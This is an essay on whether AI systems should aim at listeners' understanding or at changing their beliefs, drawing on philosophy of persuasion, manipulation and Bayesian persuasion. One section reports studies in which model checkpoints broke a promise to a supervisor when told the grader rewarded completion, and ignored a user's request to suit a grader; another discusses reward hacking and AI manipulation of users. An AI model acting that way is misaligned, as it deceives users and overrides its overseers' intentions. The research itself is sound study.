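# Explaining and persuading: whether AI systems should aim at understanding or at belief change

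## Belief, understanding and what it means for a system to have an objective

Explaining something to people means trying to get them to understand it. Persuading them means trying to get them to believe it or act on it. People often do both with the same words. A doctor who explains how a vaccine works, for example, usually hopes that the patient will take it. Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, now produce explanations and arguments for very many people. Their developers can train or instruct them to change what readers believe, or to make readers understand. Whether those are two different objectives depends on what "belief", "understanding" and "objective" mean.

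### Belief and belief change

The simplest philosophical account treats belief as assent. To believe that the sky is blue is to say "yes" to that claim, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) puts it. But people say yes with different degrees of conviction. In the same encyclopedia's *Formal Representations of Belief*, Sophia believes more firmly that Vienna is the capital of Austria than that Vienna has more people than Budapest. Philosophers call the strength of a belief a degree of belief, a degree of confidence or a credence. The textbook chapter *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* uses all three terms for the same attitude.

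Credence runs from 0, certainty that a claim is false, to 1, certainty that it is true. The introductory text *Epistemology, Probability, and Science* assigns "All bachelors are unmarried" a credence of 1 because it is true by definition. It connects credence to everyday talk of belief by treating outright belief as credence above some threshold.

Belief change is a shift in how likely a person thinks a claim is. Degrees matter because most messages move people only a little. If a resident's credence that the tap water is safe rises from 0.3 to 0.45, her belief has changed, even though by most thresholds she still does not believe the water is safe. Researchers usually measure belief change by asking the person before and after a message. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) points out that in a long conversation, these two measurements can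 show that a belief changed, but not where in the dialogue it changed or what changed it.

Psychologists often measure attitudes, which are broader than beliefs. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) uses the standard definition of attitude change, a change in the direction or strength of someone's evaluation of an object, idea or policy. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, lists beliefs, feelings and behaviour as the components of an attitude. His attitude to his car, for example, depends partly on believing it is reliable and partly on enjoying driving it. A message can therefore make people like a policy more without changing any of their beliefs about it, so it is worth checking what participants in a persuasion experiment rated.

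### Understanding and comprehension

Understanding an account means being able to say what it claims, apply it to new cases and see how its parts support one another. The emphasis on ability comes from philosophers such as Catherine Elgin and Henk de Regt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on understanding illustrates their view with car mechanics, who can make sense of an engine they have never seen before and predict how changing one part will affect the others.

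Two cases in the same entry show belief without this ability. In Duncan Pritchard's case, someone learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides. She now knows why the tides rise and fall, but Pritchard expects her to keep asking until she grasps how the cause produces the effect. She could not explain, for instance, why most coasts have two high tides a day instead of one. In Alison Hills's moral case, a person can accept on somebody's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, yet have only a dim sense of how owing that help bears on whether giving is right.

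Some philosophers doubt that ability distinguishes understanding from knowledge. Emily Sullivan argues that ordinary knowledge requires abilities too, and Kareem Khalifa thinks the abilities involved in understanding are ordinary ones. This disagreement matters less for measuring understanding, since both sides agree that people who understand can do certain things, and a test can check whether they do them.

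Comprehension is the part of understanding that a test can measure, whether or not the person accepts the content. A comprehension test asks people to state a claim, apply it to a new case, or predict what would happen if something changed. Asking them whether they understood is a poor substitute. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel observed that a bad explanation can give people a sense of having understood, and De Regt later argued that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how the pedals drive a bicycle, but are often badly mistaken.

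Philosophers also disagree on whether belief is part of understanding. Hannon's *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding* lists this among the field's main questions. Baumberger holds that a definition of understanding must include a commitment condition, meaning that a person who understands an account must in some way be committed to it. Comprehension does not require belief, since a student who rejects evolution can comprehend natural selection well enough to get full marks on an exam about it.

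### Four listeners

Since comprehension and belief can vary separately, a listener can end up in any of four states:

- She understands and believes: a sailor can explain why her harbour has two high tides a day, and accepts that the moon is the main cause.
- He understands and does not believe: a historian can work out where Mars should appear on Ptolemy's earth-centred system, and is sure that the earth goes round the sun.
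- She believes without understanding: Pritchard's learner accepts the moon's role in the tides on good authority and can say nothing more about it.
- He neither understands nor believes: a visitor to the coast has heard people mention the moon, takes it for superstition and has no idea what the claim is.

Real people fall somewhere between these, because both belief and comprehension come in degrees. But the historian and Pritchard's learner show why the choice of measure matters. If we judge a teacher only by whether students believe, the learner counts as a success and the historian as a failure. Judging the same teacher by comprehension reverses both results.

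### How a language model comes to answer as it does

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They run it over an enormous body of writing and adjust the numbers inside it so that it gives a higher probability to the token, a word or piece of a word, that actually comes next. The resulting model continues text, which is different from answering a question. Lambert (2025) shows the difference in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training. He gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model that has had only this first stage, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a stray date or two from that year and a note about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has also had the later stages, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

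Those later stages are post-training, further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text. Lambert describes three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect good answers and train the model to produce similar ones. In preference tuning, people compare answers and say which they prefer. Developers commonly use these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to score new answers in the raters' place. The newest method replaces the raters with a program that checks the result, for example by running a test on a piece of code. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training runs that went wrong, sums up the sequence as form, then taste, then judgment.

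The last two methods rely heavily on reinforcement learning. The model writes one or more answers to a question, and a grader, which may be a reward model or a checking program, scores each one. Training then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the cycle repeats with new questions.

The score is this loop's only standard for a good answer. Developers could base it on how much a rater likes the answer, how far the answer shifts a listener's stated credence, or how well the listener does on a short quiz afterwards. The algorithm would run the same way in each case, but over time it would favour different answers.

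### Three things that go by the name of objective

People who say that a system "has an objective" may mean any of three things, which can differ from one another. They may mean the reward that developers used in training, the goal that someone wrote into the prompt, such as "help the reader see both sides", or the aim that the system actually pursues.

Developers may want learners to understand, but they reward something they can score. Lambert calls the reward signal in preference tuning "at best a proxy objective". *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) reports a definition from research on reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in such a proxy. A proxy is hackable if, for some pair of behaviours, it gives the higher score to the one that is worse by the true standard. Explanations can easily produce such a pair. If raters judge two explanations by how clear each one feels,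 Hempel's worry applies directly, and a smooth wrong account may outscore a demanding right one. Score and purpose also diverge in practice. Verma describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

Prompts also leave things out. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes the prompt as a lossy version of what the user has in mind, because it omits requirements the user never thought to state and alternatives the user had already rejected. Someone who types "convince my father to take his blood-pressure tablets" probably also wants the father to know what the tablets are for, though the prompt does not mention it.

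A speaker's aim is the hardest of these to observe. We ask people about their intentions, but for a program it is safer to ask what its behaviour keeps tracking when circumstances change. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right instead. As long as the coin lay at the right-hand end of the level, an observer could not tell which of the two it had learned.

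Højmark and his co-authors, at OpenAI and the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, built a test for the same ambiguity in language models. A model that follows its grader and a model that follows its developers behave identically whenever grader and developers agree, so the researchers arranged for them to disagree. They trained two copies of one model on different sets of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other stated the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

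They ran this on intermediate versions of o3, an OpenAI model, saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time after reading that it rewards honesty. An earlier version did so 40% and 24% of the time. The two copies differ only in the documents, so the gap measures how much behaviour depends on what the grader is said to reward. That dependence grew during training. The public never used these versions, so the results are weak evidence of how common such behaviour is in released models. They do establish that a model can act on what the grader rewards, against its developers' wishes.

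A prompt and a reward can also conflict within a single exchange. In one transcript from Højmark and colleagues, a user asks for an odd number, but a stray block of data reveals that the grader rewards even ones, and the model disregards the user's request. The researchers say they cherry-picked their transcripts, so the example shows only that this happens.

People do something similar by simpler means. McKenna describes a historian who argues for a favourite figure by choosing only the flattering facts and presenting them in a plain style that looks impartial. Every sentence may be accurate, but the reader takes the result for an explanation.

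### One paragraph, three objectives

Definitions of explaining and persuading usually refer to purpose. McKenna adopts Daniel O'Keefe's account of persuasion as a successful, intentional effort to influence someone's mental state through communication, where that person has some freedom. McKenna adds that the persuader means to push the other person's attitude in a particular direction. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of what the social sciences can teach designers of AI systems, describes explaining as a social process whose general goal is to give the listener enough information to understand the causes of an event. Miller concedes that people also explain for other reasons, including persuasion. A system's explanations might serve to win the user's trust, while the user only wants to understand the decision.

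Developers can train or instruct a system to pursue three distinct objectives. A system with a target-belief objective succeeds when the listener moves towards a conclusion that somebody chose in advance. A system with an accurate-belief objective succeeds when the listener's beliefs match the truth or the evidence. The success of a system with a comprehension objective depends on what the listener can state, apply and predict, whatever they believe.

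*On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) contains a pure case of a target-belief objective. One language model is given a fact with a false answer in place of the true one and has to persuade a second model that the false answer is correct. The first model's score is the share of facts on which it succeeds, whereas an accurate-belief objective would penalise each success.

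The contrast is much harder to see when the conclusion is true. Suppose three tutors, each trained on one of the objectives, teach a reader who has no opinion about the tides. The first tutor's target is the belief that the moon is their main cause. All three might well write the same paragraph, clearly explaining that the moon pulls harder on the near side of the earth than on the far side and so raises the water on both. The reader becomes more confident of the claim, the claim is true, and she can now answer questions about it, so each tutor earns a high score. Nobody could tell from the paragraph which reward had produced it. If two of these objectives can produce the same words, how do explaining and persuading differ as acts?

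## Whether explaining and persuading differ in aim, in method, in wording or in result

Explaining and persuading might differ in wording, so that explanations and persuasive messages are different kinds of text. They might differ in method, with explainers giving reasons and persuaders using tricks. They might differ in result, so that a message explains if people come away understanding it and persuades if they come away convinced. Or they might differ in the speaker's aim, in which case two people could use the same words and the same method, with the same effect, and still be doing different things.

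### One leaflet, two authors

An invented case is difficult for all four views. Ruth and Daniel work for different health departments, and each is writing a leaflet for parents about the measles vaccine. Ruth wants parents to understand what the vaccine does and what its risks are. If a parent understood all of it and declined, she would consider the leaflet a success. Daniel wants parents to have their children vaccinated. Both write that the vaccine contains a weakened form of the virus, which prepares the body to fight the real one, that some children get a fever or a rash about a week later, that serious reactions are rare, and that measles itself can kill. The two leaflets happen to match word for word.

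Daniel mentions the fever because he knows that parents distrust a sales pitch and will find the rest more believable if he is candid, while Ruth mentions it because parents ought to know. They have no reason to write differently whenever an honest account is also the most convincing one.

On the wording view, Ruth and Daniel have done the same thing, since there is only one text. But the same sentence can be used to argue or to explain. *Understanding, Arguments, And Explanations* (2006), a conference paper, gives the example of the claim that people can be sure of God's existence because nature is so orderly. Said to a non-believer, the sentence is an argument. In a seminary class, a lecturer could use it to explain a doctrine that everyone present already accepts. The word "because" introduces a reason in both cases, and the wording doesn't show whether that reason is meant to prove something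 or to make sense of it.

Wording can still be a clue to a writer's aim, but an unreliable one. If Daniel had put a sick child on the cover, readers might have guessed his aim. McKenna contrasts a plain style, which sets out evidence and arguments explicitly, with styles that work through images, satire or personal experience. He thinks that a film of a factory farm with almost no narration can give viewers good reasons to object to factory farming, and that a viewer who changes her mind because of it responds rationally. His slanted historian, by contrast, writes in the plain style.

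### Reasons and tricks

Many everyday cases support the method view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Irving, who fails to convince Tonya with reasons and turns to other tactics. He might charm her, exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, make her feel guilty, nag her, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. Philosophers have tried to define what such tactics share. Some say that manipulation bypasses the other person's reasoning, some that it is a kind of trickery, and others that it is a kind of pressure.

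Daniel's leaflet does none of these things, but he is still trying to persuade. McKenna borrows a definition of rational persuasion from Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas. One person rationally persuades another to adopt an attitude if he causes the change only by giving reasons, the other person changes because of those reasons, and the persuader intended all of this. If parents vaccinate their children because of the facts in the leaflet, Daniel has met every condition. The distinction between reasons and tricks therefore separates honest from dishonest persuasion, but it doesn't show how honest persuasion differs from explaining.

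Klenk gives a harder case in *Interpersonal Manipulation*. A politician who does not care about the environment notices that voters do, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and wins the election. Klenk counts this as manipulation, although the arguments were sound and the voters were right to accept them. On his account, manipulators are negligent because they do not choose a means of influence for its power to reveal reasons to the other person.

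Some readers will reply that the politician was insincere and that voters who heard good arguments were not manipulated. But if Klenk is right, whether Daniel manipulates depends on why he listed the side effects. If he would just as readily have used a frightening photograph had it worked better, he is negligent in Klenk's sense, even though he never printed one. If he cares whether parents can see the reasons for themselves, he is an honest persuader. His method is the same in both cases, so the difference lies in his reasons for choosing it.

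### What the reader comes away with

The result view is partly right, because McKenna defines persuasion as something that has to succeed. "Explain" sometimes implies success too. A teacher whose class is still baffled may admit that she has not really explained the point.

Results alone are a poor way to tell whether a leaflet explains or persuades. Some of Ruth's readers will understand her leaflet and vaccinate their children, some will understand it and refuse, and some will vaccinate on trust after reading the first line. The same is true of Daniel's readers. If results settled the matter, Ruth would be persuading one family and explaining to another, whatever she was trying to do. McKenna's definition of persuasion also requires intention, so Ruth may well raise the vaccination rate in her district without persuading anybody.

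Results are also hard to use as a test because they can come late. *Understanding, Arguments, And Explanations* observes that people who lose an argument often accept the other side's view only afterwards, perhaps because they need time to absorb the reasons or do not want to lose face. An observer who judged by results might have to wait weeks to tell whether a conversation was explanation or persuasion.

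### The argument from aim

The aim view rests on four premises:

1. People explain and persuade on purpose.
2. What someone is doing on purpose depends on what would count, for that person, as having succeeded.
3. An explainer succeeds when the listener understands. A persuader succeeds when the listener moves towards a conclusion that the persuader has picked.
4. Either of these can happen without the other.

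It follows that explaining and persuading are different acts, even when the words, the method and the result are the same.

The second premise is familiar from ordinary life. Two neighbours dig identical holes, one to plant a tree and the other to find a leaking pipe. They stop at the same depth for different reasons, and if there were no pipe at that depth, only the neighbour looking for it would keep digging.

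Critics can attack the third premise by arguing that all explaining is persuading, because an explainer wants the listener to accept her account and succeeds to the extent that the listener does. On this view, all writing is persuasive. But the listener may accept only a claim about what a theory says, without accepting the theory. A historian who teaches Ptolemy's astronomy may be said to persuade her students that, in Ptolemy's system, Mars rides on a small circle carried round by a larger one, but she does not persuade them that Mars actually moves this way. Similarly, someone can show how to work out what a hypothesis predicts without saying whether the hypothesis is likely.

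The historian is also the evidence for the fourth premise, along with Pritchard's learner, who believes that the moon causes the tides but cannot say how. Some of the best-known earlier accounts of how explaining differs from persuading do not allow for a case like the historian's.

### Plato on teaching

In Plato's *Gorgias*, a dialogue from about 380 BC, Socrates questions Gorgias, a famous teacher of rhetoric, who says that his art produces persuasion in law courts and assemblies. Gorgias agrees that people who teach a subject also persuade, as an arithmetic teacher persuades pupils about odd and even numbers, so persuasion alone doesn't distinguish rhetoric from teaching. He also agrees that learning differs from believing, since a belief can be false and knowledge cannot. Socrates then separates persuasion that produces knowledge from persuasion that produces belief without knowledge,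 and Gorgias admits that rhetoric produces the second kind. Socrates adds that nobody could teach such a large crowd about such important matters in a short time.

Gorgias offers a medical example of his own as proof of the power of rhetoric. His brother Herodicus, a physician, sometimes could not get patients to take medicine or undergo surgery, and Gorgias persuaded them to do it. The patients did what was presumably good for them, but on the word of a man who knew less medicine than the doctor they had refused. Socrates concludes that a rhetorician need not know the truth about anything, so long as ignorant people think he knows more than the experts.

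This distinction concerns results, namely whether the listener ends up with knowledge or mere belief. Socrates also says that people who have learned are persuaded, which makes conviction part of learning. The teacher in Plato's account therefore aims at both true belief and understanding, and Plato has no separate word for a pupil who masters a theory but rejects it.

Aim comes up later, when Socrates compares rhetoric to cookery. He says that if a cook and a doctor competed before a jury of children over who knows which food is good for the body, the doctor would starve. He calls cookery, like rhetoric, a form of flattery because it "aims at pleasure without any thought of the best". Socrates describes his own aim in terms that a speaker who wanted only to win could not honestly use. He is "very willing to be refuted" if he says something untrue, and he thinks it a greater gain to be rid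 of a false opinion than to rid someone else of one.

### Habermas and the argumentation theorists

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguished strategic from communicative action by what the participants are oriented towards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, in strategic action one person uses another's desires and fears to get the behaviour he needs, and the other complies for her own benefit. In communicative action, both sides cooperate because they freely agree that the goal is reasonable. Habermas calls this orientation "reaching understanding" and regards it as the built-in purpose of speech.

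Habermas's "understanding" requires more than comprehension. In his theory, people understand an utterance when they know what kinds of reasons the speaker could give to support it, but a speaker reaches understanding only when the hearer takes "an affirmative position" on the claim. A parent who follows every line of the leaflet but says no has not reached an understanding with Ruth in this sense. Thomas McCarthy objected to a related step in the theory, arguing that an interpreter can understand someone's reasons without taking a position on them. If McCarthy is right, comprehension can be an aim of its own, which Habermas's pair leaves out.

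Habermas offers a useful way to fault a persuader who tells no lies. He thinks that cooperative speech can carry three claims at once: that what the speaker says is true, that it is right to say it in the circumstances, and that the speaker is sincere. Daniel's statements are true. If his department openly recommends the vaccine, he is also sincere. If he lets parents think he has no preference about their decision, he fails only on sincerity, while Ruth, with an identical leaflet, does not.

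Baurmann (1985), in *Understanding as an Aim and Aims of Understanding*, doubted that Habermas had found two separate kinds of action. Someone who wants agreement still has a goal and must choose means to it. She looks for the most relevant and forceful arguments, and she needs to know which kinds of argument the other person is open to. If he is unmoved by a valid argument because he cannot follow it, she drops it because it does not work on him. In Baurmann's example, a man wants his neighbour's help in building a house. One such man would use force or trickery if they were quicker, while another values honest relations with his neighbours too much for that, so he talks it over. For Baurmann, both men plan rationally but differ in their aims and values.

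*Understanding, Arguments, And Explanations* distinguishes explanation, which is directed at understanding, from argument, which is directed at belief, knowledge or consensus. It also describes differences in practice. Someone who argues starts by asking whether a claim is true, while someone who explains usually takes the claim as given and shows how it can be true. Arguers expect resistance, but teachers don't usually think of themselves as arguing, because students are mostly receptive. Since understanding involves know-how, explaining includes some training, and it may not add any new beliefs. A chess player can understand that her opponent moved a knight to b3 and have no idea what the move is for.

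The idea that explanations take their subject as given raises a problem for Ruth's leaflet. The leaflet describes how the vaccine protects children, which presupposes that it does. A parent who doubts this gets the disputed claim as background, without an argument for it. Ruth did not intend this, but a less scrupulous author could do it on purpose, because people reading an explanation are not on guard for hidden claims.

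People arguing online about honest discussion sometimes draw the contrast more plainly. To inform people is to give them material to think with, and to persuade them is to try to control what they conclude. Suppose a writer believes that advanced AI is coming and that this makes preventing climate change less valuable. He leaves out the second point because readers devoted to the climate would respond by dismissing the first. He believes everything he publishes, but he has chosen what to omit by its effect on one conclusion, a method that would work equally well for a soft-drink company.

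### The objection that explainers behave like manipulators

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what humans want. People who work on it would like to forbid a system to manipulate its users while still letting it inform them. Some doubt that anyone can distinguish the two, and their argument is a direct objection to the view that explaining and persuading differ in aim.

An AI system may need people to do something, which gives it a reason to influence their actions. Or its goals may include people's states of mind, which gives it a reason to influence those. Even a friendly system would at least aim for people to be happy rather than miserable. Nearly every design therefore gives the system some reason to manipulate people, so designers need a definition that separates manipulation from explanation.

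A well-meaning system that is cleverer than its listener and has something important to tell her will simplify. It will leave out irrelevant details and some that are arguably relevant, stress whatever helps her grasp its position, and play down whatever would only confuse her. A skilled manipulator does the same. Truthfulness does not separate them either, because a speaker can manipulate someone while telling her only the truth, and can even do so while telling her the whole truth, by choosing the order of the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation gives similar examples. Patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% survive it than if they hear that 10% die, and accurate nutrition labels may steer shoppers towards health and away from taste.

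The only difference left is whether the listener ends up understanding the situation better, which is hard to measure. Even with a perfect measure, rewarding a system for producing understanding means rewarding it for producing a particular state of mind in people, and that looks like rewarding it for manipulating them. This criterion also judges manipulation by its end, whereas people usually judge it by its means.

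Designers have some options even if this argument is right. Extreme manipulation still differs from explanation, so they can ban specific practices, especially while systems have limited abilities. They can also give a system values close to those of its users, so that it has less reason to manipulate them.

### Replies about teachers, tests and values

Aiming to change someone's state of mind is not in itself manipulation. Otherwise every teacher would be a manipulator, since teachers aim to leave students with a better understanding. Almost anyone who speaks to another person wants to affect that person's mind, if only to let her know the time. Baurmann made much the same point about agreement, arguing that having a goal and choosing means to it does not turn the other person into an object. Whether a speaker manipulates depends on which state of mind the speaker wants to produce, and on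 whether the speaker would give up on it rather than use bad means.

Defenders of the objection answer that some religious groups see secular schooling as indoctrination, so any judgment of teachers depends partly on our own values. They add that greater understanding tends to bring other changes, such as a more individualist outlook and less respect for tradition, to which people who value tradition can reasonably object. This is a serious point about what to teach, but it has less force against using the comprehension objective to judge a lesson. A biologist and a creationist can disagree about whether evolution belongs in the classroom and still agree on whether a pupil has described natural selection correctly.

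Critics of the objection also argue that understanding is not so hard to measure, since teachers do it every week. One suggestion is to test whether the listener can predict things she could not predict before. Researchers have begun to measure understanding and agreement separately in experiments. But teachers test a defined body of material with an agreed answer key. As the objection points out, an AI system has no such key for "understanding the situation" when people dispute which considerations are relevant. A speaker can also cheat by choosing the questions. If Daniel left the fever out of his leaflet and then wrote the quiz on it himself, his readers could still score full marks, so somebody other than the speaker has to decide what a listener ought to know.

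Better understanding does not rule out manipulation. Accurate facts about one of two slot machines can improve a gambler's overall picture and still make her switch to the worse machine. Similarly, a speaker could truthfully tell a generous man how much of his giving comes from a wish for status, and he might understand himself better and give less. If the speaker wanted the donations to stop, most people would call that manipulation.

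Another proposal avoids setting a target state of mind. The system could choose facts by how useful they would be to the listener, given what she believes and wants. The contents of a box, for example, matter more to someone who is thinking of buying it. Bad news counts against defining manipulation this way, because telling someone a sad truth she can do nothing about is useless to her in this sense but not manipulative. People also apply the standard measure of the value of information to their own decisions before they know what they will find out, so information they can ignore never looks harmful. But a speaker who already knows the facts may foresee that one of them will lead the listener to a bad choice. To act on that, the speaker needs a view about what is good for the listener, so the choice of facts again depends on values.

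The most useful reply to the objection is that designers could define explaining instead of trying to list every kind of manipulation. Security engineers face a similar choice, and admitting only what they have approved is usually safer than blocking known threats. The objection's defenders accept that explanation may be definable, but doubt that anyone can define it in a way that excludes all manipulation. That seems the right place to leave the dispute, because a comprehension objective can state clearly what the system should bring about but does not guarantee that the system's choice of topics and examples won't influence the listener's conclusions.

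The opening comparison in the objection is less damaging than it looks. Some writers infer that deliberate framing is harmless because a speaker has to frame things somehow. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry answers with a crowded subway train where passengers can't help bumping into each other. Jones uses the crush to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just before it closes. Other passengers bump people too, but nobody would say that they did what Jones did. Similarly, Ruth and Daniel both leave things out. Ruth drops what a parent doesn't need in order to follow the account, and Daniel drops what would make a parent less likely to vaccinate. These rules give the same result for most details but not for a relevant fact that counts against vaccination, so that is where an observer can hope to tell Ruth and Daniel apart.

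### Finding out what a speaker is after

Speakers with different aims can produce identical texts, so evidence about a speaker's aim has to come from what the speaker would do if something changed. Three changes are especially revealing because the three objectives call for different responses to them.

| What changes | Target-belief objective | Accurate-belief objective | Comprehension objective |
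|---|---|---|---|
| The conclusion is false | Keep the message if it still works | Argue against the conclusion | Keep explaining the account, without vouching for it |
| The listener understands and still disagrees | Try another approach | Continue only if the evidence is against the listener | Stop |
| A relevant fact cuts the other way | Leave it out if it would cost belief | Include it | Include it if the account covers it |

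A human persuader may still care whether the conclusion is true. Daniel wants children vaccinated because he thinks the vaccine works, and he would throw the leaflet away if he learned that it did not. But he judges the leaflet itself by whether it persuades. A copywriter paid for each vaccination applies only that second standard, so she would change her copy only if it stopped working. A language model with a target-belief reward is in the copywriter's position, because its developers picked the conclusion and the reward stays the same if they picked wrongly. The historian's lesson on Ptolemy also stays the same when the theory is false, but if a student asked whether Mars really moves like that, she would say no.

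Disagreement after understanding is the clearest of the three. A parent might be able to describe the vaccine, the fever and the danger of measles as well as Ruth can, and still decline. Ruth has done what she set out to do, though she may be sorry about the decision, while Daniel still wants to change the parent's mind and might mention the neighbours' children next. A speaker with an accurate-belief objective would first find out what the parent disagrees about. If the parent thinks that serious reactions are common, there is a mistaken belief to correct. If she has the facts right but minds causing a harm more than failing to prevent one, there may be nothing left to correct. Socrates, if he meant what he said to Gorgias, would also want to know whether the parent had noticed something he had missed.

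An observer could wait for the second edition to see how Ruth and Daniel treat an unwelcome fact. Suppose a new study finds that the fever is twice as common as doctors had thought. Ruth changes the figure on the front page. Daniel asks whether the change would put parents off. He may still make it, because parents who heard about the study elsewhere would stop trusting him. Unlike Ruth's, his decision depends on how likely parents are to hear about the study. A better test would therefore use an unwelcome fact that readers are unlikely to discover for themselves.

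With people, observers mostly have to wait for such occasions or ask what the person would have done, and a persuader can lie. With a language model, evaluators can create the occasion by giving the same model two versions of the evidence, one for the conclusion and one against it, and comparing what it writes. Højmark and colleagues used the same strategy when they set the grader and the developers against each other. The comparison can still mislead if the model recognises that it is a test. Mixed aims also make behaviour harder to interpret. A doctor who wants a patient both to understand the vaccine and to have it will behave like Ruth for most of the conversation and like Daniel at the end, when the patient has understood everything and is about to leave.

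## Three objectives written as formulas and worked with numbers

Under each of the three objectives, the speaker tries to maximize a number. Writing these numbers as formulas shows where the objectives differ and lets us calculate how a speaker who maximizes one scores on the other two.

Let s stand for the true state of affairs, such as a defendant's guilt, and m for a message. The speaker follows a rule for what to say in each state. Write π(m | s) for the chance that the speaker sends message m when the state is s, and p(s) for how often that state occurs. The speaker's average score is

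average score = Σ p(s) × π(m | s) × score(s, m)

where Σ means that we add up the product over every combination of state and message. All three objectives fit this formula, but they use different scores:

- Target-belief objective: the score is A(m), which equals 1 if the listener adopts the chosen conclusion after hearing m, and 0 otherwise.
- Accurate-belief objective: the score is L(s | m), the probability that the listener gives to the true state after hearing m.
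- Comprehension objective: the listener takes a test of n questions, and the score is (C₁(m) + … + Cₙ(m)) / n, where Cᵢ(m) is the chance that she answers question i correctly.

Only the accurate-belief score contains the true state s, so a false account can score as high as a true one on the other two.

### A prosecutor who never lies

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked whether a speaker can gain by influencing a rational listener who knows what the speaker is doing and why. In their example, a prosecutor and a judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction every time. The law requires him to report the full result of his investigation, but he chooses which investigation to carry out.

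Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. If the prosecutor investigates nothing, she acquits everyone. If he uses a perfect test, she convicts the 30 guilty defendants. He gets the most convictions from a less accurate test, which is positive for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. It gives 60 positive results, 30 from guilty people and 30 from innocent people. A positive result therefore makes guilt exactly 50% likely, and the judge convicts all 60.

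This test is the best possible for the prosecutor. If a guilty defendant tested negative, the prosecutor would lose a conviction he could have won. If a positive result made guilt more than 50% likely, he could allow a few more false positives and still win a conviction after each positive result.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove this with a graph. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, requires only that the judge's probabilities of guilt after the test, averaged over all defendants, equal the 0.3 she started with. Here 60% of defendants end up at 0.5 and 40% at 0, which averages to 0.3. The graph plots the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's probability of guilt. The payoff is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 up. If a straight line joins two points of this graph on either side of 0.3, the prosecutor can choose a test whose average payoff is the line's height at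 0.3. The line from a payoff of 0 at probability 0 to a payoff of 1 at probability 0.5 has a height of 0.6 there, and no other line is higher.

| Out of 100 defendants | No test | Prosecutor's best test | Perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convictions | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Correct verdicts | 70 | 70 | 100 |
| Average probability the judge gives to the truth | 0.58 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The judge learns something from the prosecutor's test, since the probability she gives to the truth rises from 0.58 to 0.70 on average. But her verdicts are no better than if she had acquitted everyone without listening, so only the prosecutor benefits in practice.

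The prosecutor gains only because a verdict depends on a threshold. If his reward were proportional to the judge's probability of guilt, no honest test could help him, because that probability always averages 0.3. The same reasoning applies to any study that scores persuasion by the average shift in credence. When a rational listener knows how the speaker selects evidence and starts with the right odds, her shifts cancel out across true and false claims. An average gain must therefore have another cause. Perhaps most of the claims were true, the listeners started with mistaken odds, or they did not allow for the selection.

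The example assumes the prosecutor reports whatever he finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is realistic in some settings. The US Supreme Court's ruling in Brady v. Maryland, for instance, obliges prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that a speaker who cannot commit to such reporting never gains more than one who can, so no prosecutor facing this judge can get more than 60 convictions. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, have since trained language models with the speaker's gain as the reward.

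### What the judge has understood

Suppose an exam asks the judge how often guilty defendants test positive, how often innocent ones do, and how likely guilt is after a positive result. For the prosecutor's test, she answers always, three in seven, and one half. For a perfect test, she would answer always, never, and certain. She gets full marks both times, so a comprehension objective with these questions can't distinguish a test that leads to 30 wrongful convictions from one that leads to none.

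If the examiner added the question "Did this defendant do it?", the judge would get 70% right in one case and 100% in the other. But this would change the objective to accurate belief, because the answer key would come from the facts of the crime instead of from an account the judge has heard.

Asking about the prosecutor's motives does not help either. The judge knows that he chose the test to get as many convictions as possible, and she still cannot order a better one. So a comprehension objective has to specify what the listener should understand, including the evidence that bears on the question, whether or not the speaker chose to gather it. As with Daniel's quiz on his own leaflet, understanding the speaker's message alone is not enough.

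The judge's understanding still protects her. If she wrongly took every positive result as proof of guilt, the prosecutor could use a test that was positive for everybody and get 100 convictions, only 30 of them correct. Because she knows how his test works, she would ignore one like that, so he can't reduce her correct verdicts below the 70 she could reach alone.

### The speaker's best message and the listener's best message

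Full information is always best for a rational listener like the judge, who starts with the right odds, because she can ignore whatever she does not need. The message that is best for the speaker can be worth nothing to her. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi and Xu, 2016) gives a second example, in which the speaker arguably has the better motive. An investor must buy one of two stocks. Each stock's short-term return is equally likely to be low (worth 0), moderate (slightly more than 1) or high (2). In the long term, a moderate stock is worth 1 and any other is worth 0. The investor cares about the short term, and his financial adviser cares about the long term.

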